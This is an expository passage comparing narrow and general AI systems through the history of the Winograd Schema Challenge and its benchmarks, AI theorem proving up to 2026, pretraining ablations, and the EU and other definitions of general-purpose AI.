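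Cyc's developers wrote its statements in CycL, a language based on formal logic, so that a program could draw conclusions nobody had entered. If Cyc contains the statements that every dog is a mammal and that every mammal has a heart, it can infer that a dog has a heart. This was a reasonable answer to Bar-Hillel's point that people know far more than they have memorized.

Cyc had a much broader aim than the expert systems of its day, but it was not a general model either, because it did not learn its knowledge from data. The company Cycorp took over the project and was still releasing new versions in 2017. After 33 years of development, Cyc still lacked the common sense of an ordinary person.

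### A test made of pronouns

In a 2011 paper, Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a way to measure progress in commonsense reasoning. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a pair of sentences about city councilmen and demonstrators that differed in one word. Levesque's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A reader gets both right by knowing that a thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small.

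A program that always picks the noun closest to the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" both times and be right once. Any trick that ignores the changed word will also be right once, because it must give the same answer to both sentences. The test used only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a trick would score 50% on average, the same as guessing.

Levesque also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve with a trick that depends on the changed word. He ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]", since pills can't be pregnant. He also ruled out a sentence about a racecar that zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

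Ernest Davis, who had defended Hofstadter's view of chess, wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour. The standard collection, WSC273, has 273 sentences. In a test on 143 schemas from it, people got 92.1% right.

Hofstadter had once expected chess to require general intelligence, but in February 2011 he wrote in an email to Davis that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the schemas.

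### From guessing to near-human scores

The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. The organizers began with a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, most from existing books, and no system did well enough to go on to the schemas. In a typical problem, from *Little Women*, Mrs. March brings a mother tea and gruel, and "she" dresses the baby as lovingly as if it were hers. The program has to work out which woman "she" is. The best of the six systems got 58% right, while people got about 90% on a similar set. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, so those programs did no better than chance on new ones.

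A 2019 experiment by Arpit Sharma helps explain why hand-written knowledge did so badly. The logical reasoning worked reasonably well, but only after a person had done the part that takes common sense. Sharma's reasoning program solved 84.2% of the schemas when a person translated each sentence into logic and supplied the relevant background facts, but fewer than half when software did the translation.

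Language models offered a way around this. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate and asked which version a language model found more probable. Comparing whole sentences is slightly unfair, because "suitcase" may simply be a more common word than "trophy". So they also tried scoring only the words after the candidate. If the candidate c takes position k in the sentence, this method picks the c with the highest value of

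Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{k−1}, c, x_{k+1}, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t > k.

In the example, the model compares the probability of "is too large" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase". The method needs no hand-written facts or training on schemas. Trinh and Le reached 63.7% accuracy, and Radford's group reached 70.7% in 2019 with GPT-2, a larger model.

Fine-tuning raised scores further. Google's BERT is pretrained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan got 72.5% by fine-tuning it on sentences from Wikipedia and an easier set of pronoun problems. By November, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) had reported 90.1% for RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, after fine-tuning it on about 41,000 new problems.

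| System | WSC273 | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules with web search, 2018 | 57.1% | – |
| Trinh and Le's language models, 2018 | 63.7% | – |
| GPT-2, no fine-tuning, 2019 | 70.7% | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned, 2019 | 72.5% | – |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande, 2019 | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3, no fine-tuning, 2020 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| T5, fine-tuned on several commonsense tests, 2021 | – | 91.3% |
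| GPT-4, few-shot, 2023 | – | 87.5% |
| People | 92.1% (143 schemas) | 94% |

*WinoWhat* (2025) gives the figure for GPT-4, and Kocijan and colleagues collected the others. GPT-3's WinoGrande score came from few-shot prompting. Its result on the original schemas is perhaps the most striking in the table, because it was within two points of RoBERTa's even though Brown's group had not trained GPT-3 on pronoun problems.

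### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi and colleagues did not believe that RoBERTa had acquired common sense. They suspected that people who write test questions unknowingly leave patterns in them, and that neural networks find those patterns. They built WinoGrande to train models and to test this suspicion.

They paid crowd workers to write pairs of sentences, giving each worker a random how-to article from which to take a word, so that the topics would vary. Other workers checked the results, and about 53,000 questions survived. The team then used an algorithm called AFLITE to remove the ones that were too easy for a machine. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, which they then discarded, and used it to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on these lists, each on a random 10,000 questions, and had each classifier answer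 the questions it had not trained on. The score of a question e was

score(e) = (correct predictions for e) / (all predictions for e).

In each round, the algorithm removed up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, provided they scored at least 0.75. It stopped when fewer than 500 qualified, which left 12,282 questions.

One of the rejected sentences was about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks "because he found them exciting", where "them" means the balls. A classifier can get this right by matching two positive words, "loved" and "exciting", without any common sense about what monkeys play with. Levesque's pairs don't prevent this, because the clue is in the word that changes between the two sentences. Matching positive words doesn't help with one sentence that survived, which says that Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less time to get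 ready for school.

RoBERTa got 79.1% on the filtered test after training on all the available examples, and 59.4% after training on about 800. The drop from 90.1% on the original schemas is some evidence that its earlier score overstated its ability. But the filtering algorithm had used RoBERTa's representation of the questions to decide which to remove, so the test was bound to be harder for RoBERTa than for people.

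The filter also damaged the test's design by often removing one sentence of a pair and keeping the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the filtered questions had no twin, so a system could ignore the changed word and still score above 50% on them. They also found questions that made little sense, including one about covering round tables with square tablecloths "because the tables/tablecloths were square". Within two years, a fine-tuned model came close to human scores on WinoGrande as well.

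### Shortcuts and leaked answers

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the Winograd Schema Challenge with the Turing test and argues that machines can exploit weaknesses in either without human-level intelligence. Yanai Elazar and colleagues made the most detailed case for this in 2021, attributing the high scores to lenient marking, patterns left in the questions, and knowledge that had leaked from the training data. When they corrected for these, existing models scored significantly lower.

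Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 schemas could be solved by simple word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. But these 37 can't explain why RoBERTa got about 246 of the 273 right. Even if it got all 37, it also got about 209 of the other 236, or 89%. More subtle patterns could still have helped it, and some neural models did worse when the two candidates swapped places, which would not make the question harder for a person.

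The schemas had been on the web for years, so models may have seen the answers in training. Brown's group found 132 of them in GPT-3's training text, though in a different format. The model's accuracy was only 2.6% lower on the examples that their check had not flagged. GLUE, a collection of language tests, also includes a set of schemas whose test questions came from an unreleased collection. The fine-tuned RoBERTa that scored 90.1% on the public schemas scored 85.6% on this set, so memorized answers can account for only a small part of its success. People scored 96.1%.

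A further objection from Elazar's group is harder to answer. A model fine-tuned on pronouns might use the fact that small things fit in large containers to interpret a pronoun, but be unable to use it for anything else. Its common sense would then be quite unlike a person's. Whether such a model counts as narrow is discussed later. The objection applies much less to GPT-3, which had no fine-tuning, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis doesn't cover such models.

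### What the schemas failed to measure

Davis, Leora Morgenstern and others who had created or promoted the challenge came to agree with Hofstadter. With Kocijan, they concluded that it was easy for people and easy to mark, as they had intended, but did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need everyday knowledge to interpret pronouns because people use it to do so. But the language models that passed the test still gave nonsensical answers to other everyday questions, and systems that solved the schemas at the time generally could not pick out the right explanation for their answers.

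This argument shows that models could pass the test without reliable common sense, but not that they had none. A system that knows many everyday facts but applies them erratically could also do well on short sentences and badly elsewhere. Kocijan and colleagues themselves thought the models would likely solve schemas on subjects missing from the collection, such as knitting or farming. Such success would be surprising if the models had learned only tricks for the existing schemas.

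The history supports the general-models view more than it supports Hofstadter's prediction. He expected ingenious methods aimed at one type of sentence, and researchers tried many of those. Neural networks built for the task without a pretrained language model never scored above 62.4% on the full WSC273. Every system that approached human accuracy started from a model with broad pretraining, and Kocijan's fine-tuning method would have been useless without one. Still, the schemas test a restricted version of commonsense reasoning, and doing well on them is only weak evidence of ability on the full version.

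In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as reading a long document and answering questions about it freely, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. General models now routinely do both, and the question is now how often they make mistakes that a person would not.

### Easy questions in 2026

On written questions, the gap between models and people has mostly closed. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal traps. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The sample of people is too small for that difference to mean much, and the test's creators have crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

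In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google looked for elementary questions that models still get wrong. They wrote questions that anyone could answer without expertise, and kept only those that at least one of five models failed at least once in four tries. They then wrote three variations on each, for a total of 544 questions in 136 families. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

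The five best of the 18 models Kelly's team tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that people averaged 90.8% on one attempt, so the best models were more accurate than the people who took the test. But Kelly's team was more interested in consistency. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, 16 answers in all, and the top five passed an average of 85.8% of families. The human figure can't be compared with this one because it is for single attempts.

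If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, its chance of getting 16 answers in a row right is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The best models did much better than that, which means their mistakes cluster in a minority of families. They are reliable on most easy questions, but a user cannot easily tell which ones they will fail.

Most of these mistakes have little to do with the kind of knowledge Lenat's staff were writing down. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% from miscounting objects. The make-up of the test explains some of this, since 58% of the questions include images. But giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with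 text, which suggests that they often fail to identify what is in the picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also showed consistent weaknesses.

The exam tests common sense less directly than its simple questions might suggest. Kelly and colleagues class only 16 of the 544 questions as commonsense and physical reasoning, and a model may get a question about mugs of hot coffee wrong by miscounting the mugs rather than through a lack of common sense.

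## Mathematical proof

In 1958, along with their forecast of a computer chess champion, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" (quoted in the mailing-list post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*). They had some grounds for optimism. With Shaw, they had already written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, though all of them were decades old.

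The forecast came true late, and a narrow system was the first to fulfill it. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, which could only derive equations from other equations, proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem that algebraists had failed to settle since the 1930s. Whether the theorem was important enough to satisfy the forecast is a matter of taste. EQP suited the Robbins conjecture because the problem can be stated in a few short equations. Most mathematics relies on a large stock of definitions and earlier results, and programs like EQP made little progress there.

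In 2024, the best systems for mathematical proof were narrow ones that could do nothing except prove theorems, but by 2026 general models were settling famous open problems.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians normally write proofs in a mixture of prose and formulas and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A proof assistant is a program that does not allow such gaps. The user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, checks every step against the rules of logic. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, the aim is to take expertise and persuasion out of the process.

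Lean is the proof assistant behind most of the results below. Suppose you want to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even. You state the theorem, and Lean displays it as a goal. You then type commands called tactics, which change the goal. One tactic uses the fact that a and b are even to write them as m + m and n + n. Another proposes m + n as half of the sum. The remaining goal is

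(m + m) + (n + n) = (m + n) + (m + n),

and a tactic for simple algebra finishes it. Lean's users have also built a shared library, Mathlib, so that nobody has to define the even numbers again.

Lean's proof-checking kernel gives an AI system something close to what the rules of Go gave AlphaZero. The system can try a step, and the kernel immediately checks whether it is legal and reliably detects when the proof is complete. But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the user intended. If someone leaves out a condition by mistake, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

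### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it treats proving a theorem in Lean as a one-player game. The position is the list of goals still to prove, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals are left. The player loses one point for each tactic, so a position that needs k more tactics is worth −k, and the scoring steers the program toward short proofs.

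A move can also split the position in two. For example, to prove that two statements are equivalent, you have to prove that each implies the other. AlphaProof must finish both halves, so it values the position by the harder one. If one half needs three more steps and the other ten, the position's value is −10.

A neural network proposed the tactics and estimated the values. The team had pretrained it on code and mathematics and fine-tuned it on human proofs from Mathlib. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero explored the network's proposals, and the team trained the network on each proof the search found.

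AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed, but nobody had millions of Lean theorems for AlphaProof to practise on. The team therefore fine-tuned Google's general model, Gemini, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about a million problems into the 80 million statements AlphaProof trained on (Nature Asia, 2025). A mistranslated problem was still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

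AlphaProof also kept learning during the test. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind's Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* reports that AlphaProof generated many variants of difficult problems and trained on them. Some variants are easier than the original, so the program could progress from those to harder ones.

### The olympiads of 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best high-school students six problems, each worth seven points, to solve in two sessions of four and a half hours on separate days. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, had solved four of that year's six problems. Their score of 28 points was at the silver-medal standard, one point short of gold. The problems AlphaProof solved included the hardest one, which only five students solved.

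The two systems had advantages that the students did not. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days of computing. The systems did not solve either of the two combinatorics problems.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, two general models, an advanced version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model, each solved five problems and scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The olympiad's graders marked Gemini's answers, and three former medallists marked the OpenAI model's.

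Google trained its model partly on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions, along with general hints on olympiad problems. OpenAI's researchers said they had used general-purpose reinforcement learning and no method specific to the olympiad.

Specialised formal provers reached the same level that summer. Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems. ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved four by the deadline and a fifth afterwards.

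| System | Year | Form of the proofs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | Formal | 4 problems, 28 points |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | Ordinary language | 5 problems, 35 points |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | Ordinary language | 5 problems, 35 points |
| Aristotle | 2025 | Lean | 5 problems |
| Seed-Prover | 2025 | Formal | 4 problems by the deadline, 5 later |

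So general models matched the specialists in 2025 without needing anyone to put the problems into a formal language. The rise from 28 to 35 points overstates the year's progress, because the gold medal cutoff also rose, from 29 to 35, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier.

### Open problems

An open problem may not be solvable with existing methods, unlike an olympiad problem, which has a short solution that its author already knows. Experts have also spent years trying to solve the open problem without success.

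In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. If you place n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In a square grid with unit spacing, most points have four neighbours at distance 1. But grid points can be 5 units apart in more ways, since 3² + 4² = 5². If you shrink the grid so that 5 becomes the new unit, most points have 12 such neighbours. Taking this idea further, Erdős found arrangements with at least

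n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model's proof replaced the grid with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory, a field that geometers had not expected to help.

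OpenAI described the system as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or equipped to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. The result is the clearest case of a general model solving a prominent open problem without a specialist component.

A paper by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, dated the following day, took a different approach. Its authors include several of AlphaProof's developers, but the new system is a hybrid in which general language models propose proof strategies and Lean verifies the steps. It solved nine open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

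In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the general model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to a new point. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map can undo such a map if a certain determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. A counterexample is easy to check by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that brute force was highly unlikely to have found this counterexample.

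OpenAI used far more computing power for its next major result. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 copies of an internal model worked together on the equations of fluid flow. After 88 hours, they had proved that a smoothly moving fluid under a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. People suggested different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and passed useful ideas between the groups. GPT-6 Astra, a released general model, then took 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version of the proof. OpenAI did not say whether the internal model had special training in mathematics.

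On October 6 OpenAI published hundreds more results from an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the model used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the release, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI tried. OpenAI reported that the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of those it tried, and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

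Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Waves can focus very strongly, but the conjecture says they do so only briefly, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the model's proof relies on a newly constructed differential equation, that it dates from October 18, and that a Lean version followed the next day.

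OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This solves half of another Millennium problem, but the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). It is unclear whether the models that produced these two proofs were general or specialised.

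FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research-level problems, gives a better idea of what a released general model can do. When the research group Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Benchmark problems have known answers, so a high score does not mean that a model can solve most open problems.

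### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) for a standard estimate of it. The hypothesis implies that

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

for some constant C, so the estimate is never far off relative to its size. It is usually stated in terms of the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine the error. All the zeros except for a well-understood set should lie on one line.

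*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt a proof. The model failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%.

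On November 20 Alpöge released a full proof he had found with Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises reporting that it took months of repeated work under expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he had the search begin in a simpler setting and then moved it to another, where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together.

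Alpöge published no paper, because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. He released 17 million lines of Lean instead. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after checking four things:

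- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not an altered one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

The last check guards against a bug in Lean itself. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption.

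Mathematicians would have had no practical way to confirm a proof of this length without a proof assistant, so it is hard to credit the result to a general model alone. But Lean does not explain the proof, so mathematicians still have to work out what its new ideas are.

Lean also gives less assurance when there is a separate written proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still true, but the Lean check does not establish whether the written argument is right.

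### How far general models overtook specialised ones

The systems behind the main results of 2026 were not all equally general, or equally well documented.

| Result | System | General or specialised? | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | Internal OpenAI model | General, according to OpenAI | Outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Claude Fable 5, with Alpöge | General | Outside mathematicians |
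| Navier–Stokes, September | Internal OpenAI model, many agents | OpenAI did not say | Lean, after the proof |
| Local smoothing, October | OpenAI model | Unclear | Lean, after the proof |
| Quantum Yang–Mills, October | OpenAI model | Unclear | Computer check and outside experts |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude, with Alpöge | General model with a proof assistant; version not named | Lean |

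General models have also become good at writing formal proofs, the task for which DeepMind built AlphaProof. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents began formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes up thousands of pages of published mathematics, and finished in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Meta's formal versions of 26 textbooks, released only that May, were full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine.

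Specialist companies still produce impressive work. In November the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. It found 96 minor errors in the published papers. But a mathematician working on an open problem can now start with a general model, which was not true when AlphaProof won its silver medal.

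This history doesn't show that broad training is necessary for mathematics. Nobody has reported comparing a leading general model with a specialised prover given the same computing power and mathematical data. A general model may also owe much of its skill to intensive training on mathematics. OpenAI says it did not train the unit distance model specifically for mathematics, but it may still have trained the model on a great deal of mathematics.

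Some people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to indicate much more than mathematical ability. Williams reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, called it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Hofstadter had a similar expectation about chess, which proved wrong because Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. Claude can do many other things, so the proof doesn't refute Yudkowsky in the same way, but it also doesn't confirm that proving the hypothesis required those other abilities.

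Williams suggests that mathematical skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as coding, and that a model might solve the hardest problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. A general model's success in mathematics also does not mean that general models will overtake specialised systems in every field. GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, still plays chess far worse than specialist engines.

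## Are pretrained and then fine-tuned models narrow or general?

RoBERTa came close to human accuracy on the Winograd schemas in 2019. Its developers had first pretrained it on books, news and web pages, then fine-tuned it only to choose between two possible answers. The fine-tuning makes it sound like a narrow system, but the pretraining was not specific to that task.

The number of victories for each kind of system depends on how we classify systems like this one. If we go by what a system can do, narrow systems were the first to reach a high standard in chess, Go, *Jeopardy!*, the Winograd schemas and olympiad mathematics, and general models were first only in translating whole documents. If we go by what a system learned from, the Winograd schemas count as a victory for general models. Olympiad mathematics might too, because AlphaProof was also pretrained, though only on code and mathematics.

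### Four tests

One way to classify a system is by its abilities after all its training is over. This is the right test for the original claim that AI-complete tasks require general intelligence, because a narrow system's success at such a task refutes the claim regardless of how the system was built.

Another way to judge a model's generality is to look at how broad its training data were. This is easy to check when developers describe their data, but it can mislead, because much of the data may have contributed nothing to the skill in question. Researchers can address this problem by training the same network without pretraining and measuring how much worse it does. Such an ablation is expensive for a large model, so developers seldom run it.

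The last test is how much human work it takes to adapt the system to a new task. The table shows how five systems do on all four tests, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the general assistant.

| System | Abilities after training | Training data | Loss if pretraining is removed | Human work to move it to a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Narrow: chess | Narrow: hand-set chess values, grandmaster games | Narrow: it had no pretraining | Narrow: design new chips and a new evaluation function |
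| AlphaZero | Narrow: one game per trained network | Narrow: its own games | Narrow: it had no pretraining | Fairly general: supply new rules and train again |
| RoBERTa tuned on WinoGrande | Narrow: chooses between two answers | General: books, news, web pages | General: probably most of its skill | In between: label new examples and fine-tune again |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Narrow, as far as WMT25 tested it: translation | General: it began as a language model | Unknown, and may vary by language | In between: fine-tune again |
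| GPT-6 Astra | General | General | General: presumably almost everything | General: write an instruction |

The entries on pretraining for the last three systems are inferences. The one for RoBERTa is based on the much lower scores of neural networks without a pretrained language model. Those networks had different designs, so the comparison is suggestive but isn't a proper ablation.

The tests agree about Deep Blue and GPT-6 Astra. They disagree about AlphaZero because the last test partly measures the training method, which was general, rather than the networks it produced. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) classes AlphaZero as narrow and reserves "general" for a program that could learn chess and then apply its expertise to shogi. François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can produce skill at any one task with unlimited prior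 knowledge or training data, so the skill is not evidence of generality. Deep Blue relied heavily on prior knowledge, and AlphaZero relied heavily on training data.

RoBERTa and Shy-hunyuan-MT are hard to classify because their abilities are narrow but their training was broad. I think we should judge ability and training separately rather than combine them into one verdict. RoBERTa's success is evidence that a system can resolve pronouns without general intelligence, and also that its developers needed broad training to produce such a system. The first finding matters to someone asking whether a task is AI-complete, and the second to someone planning to build a narrow system from narrow data.

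### What happens without pretraining

Colin Raffel and colleagues ran the removal test in 2019 while developing T5. They pretrained one copy of a network on web text and fine-tuned it on each task. They trained another copy on the tasks alone, starting from random weights.

| Task | With pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 80.9 | 50.3 |
| A mixed set of language-understanding tests (SuperGLUE) | 71.4 | 53.0 |
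| Translating English to Romanian | 27.7 | 24.0 |
| Translating English to French | 39.8 | 39.8 |

The translation scores measure overlap with a human translation, so they are not comparable with the others. Pretraining greatly improved question answering but made no difference to French translation. There were far more translated sentences for French than for Romanian, and with enough examples of the task itself, pretraining on other text added little. A skill can therefore depend on broad training only when examples are scarce. This was a small network by later standards, and the scores are a poor guide to how well it translates whole documents, so we can't infer how much Shy-hunyuan-MT depends on its pretraining. The result does suggest that this dependence would differ between Chinese and Bhojpuri.

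More examples don't always make up for a lack of breadth. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a set of artificial tasks to show why. The input includes a string of 64 zeros and ones. In each of four simple tasks, the model must determine whether the number of ones in a particular group of four positions is odd or even. In a harder task, it must do the same for all 16 of those positions together.

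You can solve the harder task by combining the answers to the simple tasks. If three of the four groups have an odd number of ones, for example, the total is odd. But a network trained only on the harder task has to learn a rule about 16 positions at once, and a partial rule is no help, since changing any one digit reverses the answer.

Michaud and his co-authors trained 40 networks on the harder task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained another 40 of the same design on a mixture of all five tasks, and 27 of these learned the harder one, typically within 200 million examples. Adding the other tasks made learning the harder one much faster, even though they took up most of the training.

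This experiment trained on everything at once, so it tests the value of broad data but not of pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived, and they point out that nobody needs to train a self-driving car on a library of text. The four simple tasks that helped were also components of the harder one, and the result gives no evidence that a network would have learned faster from unrelated tasks. If real skills work the same way, a builder of narrow systems would need to include a skill's prerequisites, which might be a much smaller set than everything on the web. However, nobody has a list of the prerequisites for translation or common sense.

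### How published definitions draw the line

Governments and researchers have defined "general" for their own purposes, and they would disagree about whether a fine-tuned translator such as Shy-hunyuan-MT is general.

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models". It defines these as models that display significant generality and are "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This test of ability is hard to apply because no one can list the tasks in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because models can use it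 to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The threshold still applied in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

For many language models, the guidelines estimate the number of training operations as

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion weights, the size of Shy-hunyuan-MT, would cross the threshold after about 2.4 trillion tokens.

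A model that crosses the compute threshold must also perform a wide range of tasks competently to count as general-purpose. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to transcribe speech. It generates text and is well over the threshold, but if it does nothing else competently, it is not general-purpose. A chess model trained with as much computation is also outside the definition. By analogy, a translator that had lost its other abilities would be outside it, while one that could still answer questions and write code might be inside, though someone would have to test it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

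Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model, by fine-tuning it, for example, normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this. The rule assigns legal duties and doesn't classify the model, so a company could make a model much narrower with a small amount of fine-tuning and still not take on a provider's duties.

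The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by 96 experts, instead counts a model as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if someone can adapt it to do so. A model that developers have adapted to a narrower set of tasks "still counts". By this definition, Shy-hunyuan-MT is general-purpose if the model it started from was.

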